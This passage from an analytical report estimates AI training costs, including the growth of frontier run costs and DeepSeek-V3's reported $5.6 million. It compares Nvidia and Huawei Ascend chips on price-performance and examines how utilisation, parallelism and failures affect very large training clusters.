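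The table supports a rate in between, with costs growing about 2.9 times a year from GPT-3's $2 million in May 2020 to Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points, and both costs are rounded, but GPT-4 falls almost exactly on the line between them. Growth since 2020 has probably been faster than 2.4 times a year, and the evidence for 3.5 is weaker than the citation suggests.

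If a training run cost $500 million in mid-2025, its counterpart in mid-2028 would cost about $7 billion at the slower growth rate and $21 billion at the faster one.

### Why cost grows more slowly than compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018. Cost should grow by that factor divided by the yearly improvement in computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues put that improvement at a factor of 1.38, which implies that cost grows by a factor of about 3.0 a year. This is higher than the 2.4 they found for cost growth, and just outside their interval.

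Part of the gap probably comes from the way they measured price-performance. Their figure of 1.38 is for 32-bit arithmetic, and they note that it misses the one-off gains from less precise formats, which developers were adopting during those years. The prices in their paper give an idea of the size of those gains. In 2016, Nvidia's P100 offered 19 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for $5,699. In 2020, the A100 offered 312 trillion for $15,000. That is about six times as much computing power per dollar in four years, or 1.6 times a year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.6 gives cost growth of 2.6 times a year, which falls to 2.4 if utilisation improved by perhaps 10% a year. The close match may be partly luck, since two chips are too few to establish a trend.

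Google's TPUs are another possible reason. Google has never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost to the company, which they put at about $5,000 per chip for every generation. That is roughly half the price of an Nvidia chip with similar performance, so models trained on TPUs look cheap. Without those models, the growth rate is 3.0, which matches the result of the simple division. If the TPU estimates are too low, the gap may be small. The growth rates for compute and cost also come from different sets of models over slightly different years, which could account for some of the difference.

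More recent figures are more consistent with each other. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's undated estimate of 3.5. Epoch AI may have reached its estimate in much the same way, in which case the agreement isn't independent evidence.

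Chip performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. A developer that can't buy Blackwell chips misses most of that saving.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

V3's training took 2.788 million H800-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

This figure is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run, and it excludes the earlier research and experiments. People often mistake it for the cost of developing the model and compare it with the billions that American companies spend in a year.

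The figure is believable as an estimate of what that one run cost. The rental rate is in line with the $1.90 to $2.20 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4's H100s. The chip-hours are also about right for a run of V3's size, since they imply utilisation of about 35%, which is unremarkable. In Epoch AI's data, other runs of between 2.5 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP cost from $3 million to $10 million. GPT-3.5, from 2022, used slightly less compute than V3 and cost about $5 million.

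DeepSeek paid a fairly ordinary price per FLOP for V3. Grok 4 cost nearly 90 times as much to train at similar hourly chip rents, but it used about 150 times as much compute, so it was cheaper per FLOP. V3 was cheap to train because DeepSeek got a strong model out of a small run, which owed more to its methods than to the price of its hardware.

The dispute over the $5.6 million is mostly about what else ought to be in the total. Cottier and colleagues' ratios give a rough idea of how much the omissions could matter:

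| What the total includes | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Final run at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million |
| Final run, experiments and failed attempts | $7–22 million |
| All of the above plus research staff | $9–44 million |
| Purchase of 2,048 chips, with servers and network (a separate figure) | $60–100 million |

The range for experiments uses the multiplier of 1.2 to 4, and the range for staff is based on an assumed 29–49% share of the total. The purchase price comes from Woodward and Rogoyski, who put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. None of these numbers is an estimate of what DeepSeek spent. Its salaries may have been lower than American ones, and it may have bought its H800s at a different price.

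The allowance for experiments could easily be too small. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek was similar, it spent more than $22 million on research and development compute for every $5.6 million that went to final runs. Some of that would have gone into models other than V3, and it is not obvious how to divide the cost of shared research among models.

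Even the largest figure in the table is far below the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4's cluster. But to repeat DeepSeek's run for $5.6 million, a company would have to find someone willing to rent it 2,048 suitable chips for two months and know in advance which design would work.

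## What a computation costs on older chips

At list prices, Nvidia's B200 provides nearly five times as much peak speed per dollar as the company's A100, and a little over twice as much as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Other reasonable prices make these gaps smaller or larger. The comparison is between single chips and excludes the losses from linking thousands of them into a cluster.

### Why newer chips do more per dollar and per joule

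A newer process makes smaller transistors, the switches in a processor's circuits. They switch faster, and more of them fit on a wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips. The wafer costs more, but the newer chip is still better value if the number of transistors per wafer rises by a larger percentage than the wafer's price.

Newer chipmaking processes lower the cost per transistor, but by less with each generation. According to *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of chipmaking, moving from 12 nm to 7 nm cuts the cost per transistor by 38%. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm cuts it by only another 19%, because the wafer costs 55% more. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) also finds that chips have become more expensive to make per unit of area, and that the energy used by memory circuits is falling more slowly than before.

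Newer chips also gain speed from less precise arithmetic, but there is little room for further gains because common formats already use only 8 or 4 bits, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A chip benefits only if its circuits support the format, and McGuire notes that Huawei's best chips in late 2025 had no native support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

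A chip's training speed depends partly on how fast its memory supplies data. An H100 can do about 300 16-bit operations in the time its memory delivers one byte, so a program that doesn't reuse each number many times leaves most of the chip idle. Training consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which allows a lot of reuse, but memory speed still limits some steps.

*Defying Moore* has a simple model of how much smaller transistors achieve by themselves. It divides a program's running time according to what holds the program up, which can be memory bandwidth, arithmetic or short delays:

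speedup = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory speedup + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup + delay share ÷ delay speedup)

For language models, the shares are roughly 26%, 64% and 10%. Moving a design from 12 nm to 3 nm could make its arithmetic 14.5 times faster, but the model holds memory bandwidth constant because it doesn't depend on the processor's node. The 26% memory share alone then limits the overall speedup to just under 4 times, and the modelled speedup is 2.9 times. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a speedup of only 1.45 times.

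The B200's peak speed is seven times the A100's, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the manufacturing process. The H100 and B200 generations both use TSMC's 4 nm process, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The B200 is still more than twice as fast as the H100, partly because it joins two pieces of silicon where the H100 has one.

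A company limited to an old process can therefore improve its chips through better design. Huawei's 910B is 20% faster than the A100 at the same rated power, on a process of the same class. But McGuire doubts that Huawei can gain much more from design, because the 910B and 910C are already among the most powerful chips anyone has made at 7 nm.

### Khan and Mann's case against old chips

The best-known early argument that old chips are too expensive for advanced AI is in *AI chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that older AI chips raise overall costs at least tenfold, mainly because of much higher electricity bills.

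Part of their work was an estimate of what the same chip would cost on different process nodes. They worked from TSMC's accounts, in roughly four steps:

1. Estimate how much TSMC invested in factories and equipment for each wafer it can process in a year. For 5 nm, this was $16,746.
2. Charge each wafer 25.29% of whatever that investment was still worth in 2020. The 5 nm equipment was new, so the charge was $4,235. The 7 nm equipment had been losing value since 2018, so its charge was only $2,330.
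3. Scale up to a selling price. Depreciation had averaged 24.93% of TSMC's revenue, so they assumed it made up the same share of every wafer's price.
4. Divide by the number of chips per wafer, which rises as the circuits get denser.

CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives the results for a large hypothetical chip about the size of a high-end graphics processor:

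| Process | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Chips per wafer (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

On these numbers, the 5 nm chip is no cheaper to buy than the 7 nm one, but it is cheaper to run because it uses 30% less power for the same performance.

Scotten Jones, whose company sells a competing cost model, disputes the method. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, points out that TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, so even brand-new 5 nm capacity loses less than 20% a year, and 90 nm capacity has no book value left to lose. Profit margins also differ between nodes. Jones concludes that the CSET estimates are too low for old nodes and too high for 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. If so, 5 nm chips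 were somewhat better value than the table suggests. (Wafer prices have not fallen since. Epoch AI now uses a median of $17,500 for 5 nm and $20,000 for 3 nm.)

The tenfold penalty is for chips from much older factories and does not apply to the chips Huawei makes today. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), a shorter companion paper, repeats the claim that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective over a three-year life, but it defines "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm or smaller, which includes Huawei's 7 nm chips.

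*Defying Moore* goes further and argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could outperform both the A100 and the H100 on AI work. Its evidence comes from modelling and simulation rather than a chip on sale. It covers only training on a single server, and most of its test programs are older and smaller than a modern language model. The study gives good reason to doubt that the process node alone determines a chip's performance, but it is a weak basis for planning a frontier training run.

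### The chips side by side

| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Power (watts) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | $19,000 | 6.7 | 300 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | $24,000 | 13 | 400 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | $44,000 | 22 | 700 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | $35,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
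| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | $16,000 | 22 | 400 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | $26,000 | 29 | 700 | 3.2 |

The specifications and price-performance figures come from Blablová and Rahman, and most of the prices are calculated from those figures. The B200's price is an estimate, while the other Nvidia prices are meant to be release prices.

Huawei's roadmap also included two versions of an Ascend 950 for 2026. There is no price to compare for either version, but McGuire says both have a lower TPP than the 910C, so a newer Huawei chip isn't necessarily faster.

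The prices are the least reliable figures in the table. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, a database of AI chips, takes release prices from news coverage and price archives when the manufacturer's documents don't give them. Cottier and colleagues put the A100 at $15,000, compared with $24,000 in the table. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, far below the $44,000 in the table.

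### One large run on five chips

Suppose a developer wants to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about Grok 4's total, in 100 days. The cluster has to deliver 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, that requires a combined peak of 1.65 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 167,000 H100s.

The table below uses the list prices above and assumes electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. It spreads each chip's price evenly over four years, so the 100-day run accounts for about 7% of it. The calculation doubles each chip's rated power to allow for cooling and the rest of the server. This is a little generous, because IFP's maximum power figures for A100, H200 and B200 servers are 1.8 to 2 times their chips' combined rated power.

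| Chip | Chips needed | Price of the chips | Power | Electricity | Run's share of chip price plus electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 530,000 | $12.7 billion | 424 MW | $81 million | $950 million |
| H100 | 167,000 | $7.4 billion | 234 MW | $45 million | $550 million |
| B200 | 74,000 | $2.6 billion | 147 MW | $28 million | $200 million |
| Ascend 910B | 440,000 | $7.0 billion | 352 MW | $68 million | $550 million |
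| Ascend 910C | 220,000 | $5.7 billion | 308 MW | $59 million | $450 million |

These totals leave out the price of servers and networks, which would roughly double the hardware cost. Leaving these out probably favours older chips, because a cluster with three times as many chips needs more cables and switches.

The run costs 2.2 times as much on the 910C as on the B200, assuming equal utilisation, which is optimistic for a large Ascend cluster. If the 910C cluster ran at only 25% utilisation, it would need 308,000 chips to finish on time, and the run would cost about $630 million, 3.1 times the B200's total.

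Cheap electricity does much less to change the result. The following figures show the cost of the 910C run as a multiple of the B200 run, with the B200's owner getting 35% utilisation and paying $0.08 per kilowatt-hour:

| Price of power for the 910C cluster | 910C at 35% utilisation | 910C at 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| $0.04 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Free | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Even if the Chinese developer paid $0.04 per kilowatt-hour for electricity and the American developer paid $0.20, the top of Epoch AI's range for Grok 4, the 910C run would still cost 1.7 times as much as the American run at equal utilisation. Cheaper electricity reduces only the energy share of the bill, which is about 13% for the 910C here and would be smaller if servers and networks were included.

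Electricity matters more to a developer that already owns old chips and has no better use for them, because the cost of another run is then mostly power. On a paid-off A100 cluster, the electricity for this run would cost $81 million, less than half of what the run would cost on new B200s. The run would need 530,000 A100s, and it is unclear whether anyone in China has that many to spare.

### Are advanced chips only a way to save money?

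Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks China can manage the extra cost of using older chips. Each older chip does less work, so a developer needs more of them, but China can save money elsewhere. Better software reduces the number of chips a model needs, and Chinese developers often publish their models, which lets them share improvements. Kumar thinks China also has lower costs for engineers, data, energy and infrastructure, is good at packaging and connecting chips, and is adding power supply much faster than the United States. Many uses, such as facial recognition and driver assistance, need only modest models, and the state will pay extra for military systems if it has to.

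The first step of this argument is right. The calculations in a training run don't require a B200, and paying two or three times as much for chips would not by itself stop a large company or a government.

The savings elsewhere are less convincing, at least for frontier models. Based on Cottier and colleagues' cost shares, doubling the hardware cost would add 47–64% to the cost of developing a model, and China would have to cut engineers' pay to almost nothing to offset that. Better software does reduce costs, but American developers can use most of the same improvements.

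Kumar's point about packaging depends on Huawei's large systems, which he says are more powerful than any Nvidia system. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which Khan co-wrote, calls such comparisons misleading, since anyone can get a more powerful system by connecting more chips. Nvidia's top Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much computation per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system of 384 910C chips.

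The best evidence for Kumar's view may be Blablová and Rahman's finding that the Ascend 910B matched the H100 on price-performance in 2022. The 910B had a little over a third of the H100's speed and price, so both chips offered about 22 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Judging by this comparison alone, older manufacturing would carry no cost penalty.

But the 910B matches the H100 in computing power per dollar only if the H100's price is high. At the $26,000 that buyers paid in 2025, the H100 offers about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar, roughly 60% more than the 910B at its list price.

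Huawei's price may also not reflect the full cost of making the chip. IFP cites estimates that only 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend chips work, compared with a likely 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. Blablová and Rahman say that Chinese manufacturers need state support to bear the cost of low yields. A subsidy shifts some of that cost from AI developers to the state.

Low yields, however, are probably a bigger problem for the number of chips than for the price of each one. CSET estimated that TSMC would sell a large 7 nm processor for $233. If only one in eight worked, instead of most of them, the price might rise about fivefold, to a little over $1,000, which is still a small part of the 910B's $16,000 price. SMIC's costs per wafer may be well above TSMC's, and the finished product also includes expensive memory.

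According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so Ascend prices from those years may also be weak evidence of what the chips cost to make at SMIC in China.

Blablová and Rahman warn that the 910B's slower memory and interconnect make it less useful than the H100 for large modern workloads. At list prices, the 910B offers about a third more memory bandwidth per dollar, but each chip has less of it. A developer therefore needs more chips to get the same total, and has to move more data between them.

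### A penalty that grows

Even if Huawei did match Nvidia's price-performance in 2022, it had fallen behind by 2024, when the best Nvidia chip offered 64 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the best Huawei chip 29 billion. Huawei's price-performance had improved by about 15% a year, while Epoch AI estimates a worldwide average of about 49% (90% interval 36% to 66%). If both rates continued, the gap would double in less than three years. Huawei's rate is uncertain because it is based on only two chips, but the Ascend 950's lower TPP does not suggest that Huawei is about to improve faster.

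McGuire finds a larger gap between single chips. He calculates that the best American chip had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best Chinese one in late 2025, and will have 17 times as much by the second half of 2027. These ratios don't measure the extra cost of training on Chinese chips, because the American chips also cost more and TPP fully counts 4-bit speed, which developers may not be able to use in training.

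Chips go out of date for frontier work even when they still function. Fortune (2026) reports that owners must replace them every few years to remain cost-competitive. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. IFP expects this period to shorten, since Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year.

### How large the penalty is

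How much more a computation costs on older chips depends heavily on which price is used. The table shows the cost per unit of peak speed for each Nvidia chip, relative to a Blackwell chip. The rental column is based on the median cloud prices IFP collected, divided by the 16-bit speeds listed earlier.

| Chip | List prices | Epoch AI's estimated sale prices | Cloud rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
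| V100 | 9.6 | – | 1.9 |
| A100 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| H100 or H200 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| H20 | – | 5.5 | – |

List prices exaggerate how much more computation costs on old Nvidia chips, because sellers have to charge less once something better is available. A V100 rents for so little that each unit of computation costs less than on an A100, although the V100 is poorly suited to training large models. IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s, including networks and power, costs around 50% more than a B300 cluster of the same total speed. The H20 is the worst value for training because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed, but it kept its fast memory, which makes it better suited to serving users.

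For the 910C, list prices give a penalty of 2.2, while IFP's comparisons give penalties from about 1.7 to 2.9. IFP estimates that the H200 offers 16% more processing power per dollar than the 910C and 70% as much as the B300, which implies that the B300 offers about 1.7 times as much as the 910C. In an earlier report, IFP said that the B30A, a proposed half-size Blackwell chip for China, offers 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the 910C. That figure probably includes 4-bit speed, and would be about 1.9 at 8 bits.

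All of these figures use theoretical peaks, which seem to overstate the 910C's performance relative to the H100's. DeepSeek's tests found that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, whereas the specifications imply 76%. Blablová and Rahman take the 60% as a share of the H100's theoretical peak, and conclude that the 910C reached 80% of its own peak. But the H100 reaches only 70–75% of its peak in practice, so if DeepSeek compared the two chips' actual performance, the 910C reached less than 60% of its peak. Using 60% instead of 76% raises the estimated cost of a computation on the 910C by about a quarter.

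A computation therefore probably costs 2 to 4 times as much on the best Chinese chip of 2024–25 as on Nvidia's Blackwells, before any losses from running a large cluster. It costs about 1.5 to 2 times as much on the H100 and H200, and about 2 to 3 times as much on the A100 at current prices.

The 910C's penalty would be about 4 to 6, outside its range, if an American developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic while the 910C had to stay at 16 bits. The penalty could also exceed the range against a company that designs its own chips. Epoch AI's data imply that Google gets nearly eight times as much peak performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as a buyer gets from a 910C at list price, but this compares Google's procurement cost with a market price.

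A twofold to fourfold cost penalty equals about two to three and a half years of recent progress in price-performance. The delay in the size of training runs is shorter, because frontier compute has grown faster than chips have become cheaper. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a Chinese developer with the same budget as its American rivals could afford a run as large as theirs were six months to a year earlier, provided it could buy enough chips.

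## Making many weaker chips work as one machine

The comparison of a Grok 4-sized run on 220,000 Ascend 910Cs and on 74,000 B200s assumed that both clusters reach the same utilisation. They may not, because all the chips wait for the slowest one, and the wait tends to get longer as the cluster grows. Doubling the number of chips therefore usually makes training less than twice as fast, and cost rises faster than size.

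Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has one of the few published measurements of how utilisation falls as clusters grow. It was 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. If every further doubling reduced utilisation by the same proportion, it would be about 20% lower on 220,000 chips than on 8,192. On 74,000 chips it would be 14% lower, so the larger Ascend cluster's utilisation would be only about 7% below the Nvidia cluster's. This is a long extrapolation from two points and leaves out failures, but it suggests that size alone raises the cost moderately.

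### Four ways to split a model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each with its own parameters. Engineers can divide the training text, the layers, or the parameters within each layer among the chips. Large training runs usually combine several of these methods.

| Method | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the text | Corrections to the parameters, once per update |
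| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large table of parameters | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results passed from one group of layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to and from their experts |

Tensor parallelism sends data most often, so engineers try to confine it to chips with fast links between them. Data parallelism needs less traffic, but every copy of the model has to fit in memory. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each chip stores only part of the parameters and fetches the rest one layer at a time, which saves memory but adds traffic.

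Chips with little memory therefore need a better network. The 910C contains two processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. A simple layout would have required splitting each large table across four processors to make the model fit. Before the engineers tuned the system, communication took 52% of the processors' working time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 48% of that communication, pipeline parallelism for 37%, and expert parallelism for 15%.

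In another test, expert traffic was the biggest problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, trained a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 910Cs. Communication that the system could not overlap with other work took 31% of each step, and most of that came from sending tokens to and from their experts. FSDP traffic took only 3% of each step. The two teams used different models and split them differently, so a fix for one model's bottleneck may not help another much.

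### Why a bigger cluster spends more time waiting

Data parallelism is the easiest way to use more chips, but it runs into a limit on batch size, the amount of text that goes into each update. A larger batch gives a more accurate correction, and beyond a certain point the extra accuracy is hardly worth anything. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with a simple formula:

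text needed = minimum text × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a model needs twice the minimum amount of text to reach a given quality. At three times that size, it needs four times the minimum. A developer can therefore finish sooner by using more chips and larger batches, but will use more computation in total.

If the batch stays the same size as chips are added, each chip has less to do between updates. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches contained 15,360 text sequences, or 7.5 for each of its 2,048 chips. On 220,000 chips, about 14 chips would have to share each sequence. A frontier run would probably use larger batches, but perhaps not a hundred times larger. Meta doubled its number of chips while keeping the batch constant, and attributed the drop from 43% to 41% to this effect.

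Small batches also make pipelines less efficient. A pipeline works like an assembly line, with the later stages idle at the start of each update and the earlier ones idle at the end. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into smaller pieces. In the basic schedule, the idle share is:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (pieces + stages − 1)

China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on a family of models trained on Ascend chips, gives the example of a pipeline with four stages and work split into eight pieces, which leaves the chips idle 27% of the time. If the developer doubles the number of chips by adding a second copy of the pipeline, each copy gets four pieces. The idle share then rises to 43%, so the work gets done only 1.57 times as fast.

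On a test cluster of 1,024 processors, China Telecom's engineers reduced the time per training step from 36.4 to 34.2 seconds by giving each chip several groups of layers. They reduced it to 31.8 seconds by replacing the pipeline with a form of fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which was practical because Huawei's fast links could carry the extra traffic. They also widened the model and reduced its layers from 60 to 45, and training sped up by about 10%.

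Larger clusters are also more likely to have a late chip in any given step. If each chip is late in 1 of every 100,000 steps, late chips delay about 0.5% of steps in a cluster of 512 chips, 8% with 8,192 chips and 89% with 220,000.

China Telecom measured a similar effect in the ordinary processors that hand work to the AI chips, which are sometimes delayed by background tasks. Keeping these tasks away from training increased throughput by 1–2% on 512 cards and 5–10% on 8,192. For an earlier family of models, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 1–2% in small tests and 10–15% in large ones. These results are good evidence that waste grows with cluster size and that engineers can remove some of it.

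Some of the waste comes from a power-saving feature. Ascend chips lower their clock speed when they seem to be idle, and TeleChat3's design produced so many very short operations that the chips slowed down during training. Changing the firmware increased throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 devices.

### Failures and checkpoints

Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is about one every three hours, or one for every 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for almost six years between interruptions, but a cluster of 220,000 would have one about every 14 minutes.

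In the simplest setup, one failure stops the whole cluster. Tripling the number of chips then triples both the number of failures and the number of chips each failure leaves idle, so the wasted chip-time grows ninefold.

Developers limit the damage with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters and the other data needed to continue training. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat whatever the cluster had done since. A checkpoint preserves all earlier progress, but it cannot recover the work done after it or the time spent restarting. Saving more often means less work to repeat but more pauses:

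share of time lost ≈ save time ÷ interval + (half the interval + restart time) ÷ time between failures

A standard approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2 × save time × time between failures). The table below assumes that each save pauses training for 10 seconds and that every chip is as reliable as Meta's H100s were.

| Cluster | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost with 5-minute restarts | Time lost with 1-minute restarts |
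|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 8 minutes | 7% | 5% |
| 74,000 B200s | 41 minutes | 4 minutes | 21% | 11% |
| 220,000 Ascend 910Cs | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 52% | 23% |

The formula overstates the loss when failures are very frequent. A fuller calculation for the 910C cluster with five-minute restarts still gives a loss of about 40%. The first row is roughly consistent with Meta's report that over 90% of its training time was effective.

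The 910C figures are only illustrative, because the chip may fail more or less often than the H100, and failure rates usually fall as engineers get to know a system. A developer with 220,000 chips would also have strong reason to make restarts faster, or to let the rest of the cluster continue while one part recovers. But without such improvements, failures could waste more of a large Ascend cluster's time than all the waiting described above.

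Spare machines make restarts faster, but they cost money. The American company Reflection trained its Beam model on Nvidia GB300s, which come in racks of 72. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main job used only 64 chips per rack. The other eight, or 11%, ran less important work and were ready to take over when something broke. Having spares was one of several reasons for this arrangement.

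### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

The H800's main weakness was its links to other chips in the same server, which were less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek-V3 was awkward to train on such chips because it sends every token to eight of its 256 specialised experts in almost every layer. Without workarounds, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

DeepSeek's technical report describes several countermeasures. The engineers saved enough memory elsewhere to do without tensor parallelism. They spread each layer's experts across 64 chips in eight servers and sent each token to at most four of those servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and faster links inside the server then carry it to its experts.

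The links inside a server were 3.2 times as fast as those between servers, so in the time a token took to reach a server, the links inside could pass it to about three experts. DeepSeek calculated that the model could have used 13 experts per token instead of eight without increasing communication time.

A schedule called DualPipe then hid most of the remaining delay. It pairs the forward pass for one piece of the batch with the backward pass for another, so the chips can compute on one while they send data for the other. DeepSeek also wrote its own communication programs and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to run them.

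With these measures, DeepSeek reached about 35% utilisation, which is normal for a large run. A slow interconnect therefore needn't ruin utilisation if a developer designs the model and software around it. But DeepSeek gave up 15% of its processing units, and the work required skilled engineers.

DualPipe also doesn't suit every chip. It keeps two copies of the parameters, which takes up memory. *SLAI T-Rex* rejects a later version of it for V4-Pro on Ascend because the processors were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 gigabytes of memory, and because expert traffic, which DualPipe is best at hiding, was a small part of the problem.

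### Huawei's SuperPods

Huawei has taken the opposite approach and added more networking. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 48 servers, so that any chip can send data to any other at almost the same speed as to its neighbour. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives the speed as 392 gigabytes per second in each direction. The system fills 16 racks, four of which contain only networking equipment.

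Beam's GB300s had faster links, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, but only within a rack of 72 chips. The 910C is a much slower chip, so relative to its peak 16-bit speed it has about 30% more link bandwidth than a B200 with the same links as Beam's chips. The network is one of the few areas where Huawei's hardware compares well with Nvidia's.

Using many weaker chips takes more power and optical equipment. Nvidia can connect the chips in one rack with copper cables, which use little energy but work only over short distances. Links across the 16 racks of Huawei's system need optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated that each system needs 6,912 transceivers and draws about 559 kilowatts. That is almost 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or twice the 910C's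 rating. Power is a small part of the cost of training, so this may be a sensible trade.

The fast network only connects chips within the same system, which Huawei calls a SuperPod. Sun and colleagues describe the links between SuperPods as roughly ten times slower than those inside. A cluster of 220,000 910Cs would consist of about 570 CloudMatrix systems, so it would still rely heavily on the slower network. In September 2025 Huawei announced two larger SuperPods that use newer chips. One, planned for late 2026, would have 8,192 Ascend 950s, and the other, planned for late 2027, would have 15,488 Ascend 960s. If they work as advertised, they would greatly reduce the number of slow connections.

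Fast links also need software that can use them. In a test on 16 processors, Sun and colleagues compared their version of FSDP with the one in PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework. PyTorch's version spent time packing data into larger bundles, and many of the bundles were an inefficient size for Huawei's links. Without the bundling, the links carried 125 gigabytes per second instead of 57, and each training step took 30% less time.

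### Utilisation on Ascend and Nvidia chips

| Run | Chips | Model | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | About 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 30% |
| Sun and colleagues, small test | 64 Ascend 910C | 7 billion, dense | 48% |
| Sun and colleagues, large test | 384 Ascend 910C | 505 billion, mixture of experts | 19% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | Ascend 910C | 1.6 trillion, mixture of experts (post-training) | 34% |
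| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 405 billion, dense | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 671 billion, mixture of experts | 35% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 501 billion, mixture of experts | about 13% |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The DeepSeek-V3 and Beam figures are calculated from the size and length of each run, and the others come from the developers. China Telecom's reports on TeleChat3 and Xing4 mostly give relative improvements, which don't show what share of the chips' peak speed the runs used. Liu and colleagues say TeleChat3's training scaled almost linearly to thousands of devices, but the gains they found from fixing delays on large clusters suggest this took a lot of work.

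The Beam figure is low partly because of how it is calculated, so the table does not by itself show that a 910C does better than a GB300. The standard rule for training compute gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 6,144 chips and 21.9 days, that is about 290 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 13% of the B200's 16-bit peak. This average includes any stoppages, and the rule leaves out the compute used for attention, so utilisation while the run was working normally must have been higher.

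The 19% from the large test covers 21 consecutive steps, which took less than three minutes. Nothing broke in that time, and a real run would average less. Sun and colleagues include the attention calculations in this figure, and they seem to assume a peak of 353 trillion FLOP/s for each of the 910C's two processors. Using the chip's published specification instead would reduce the 19.1% to about 18%.

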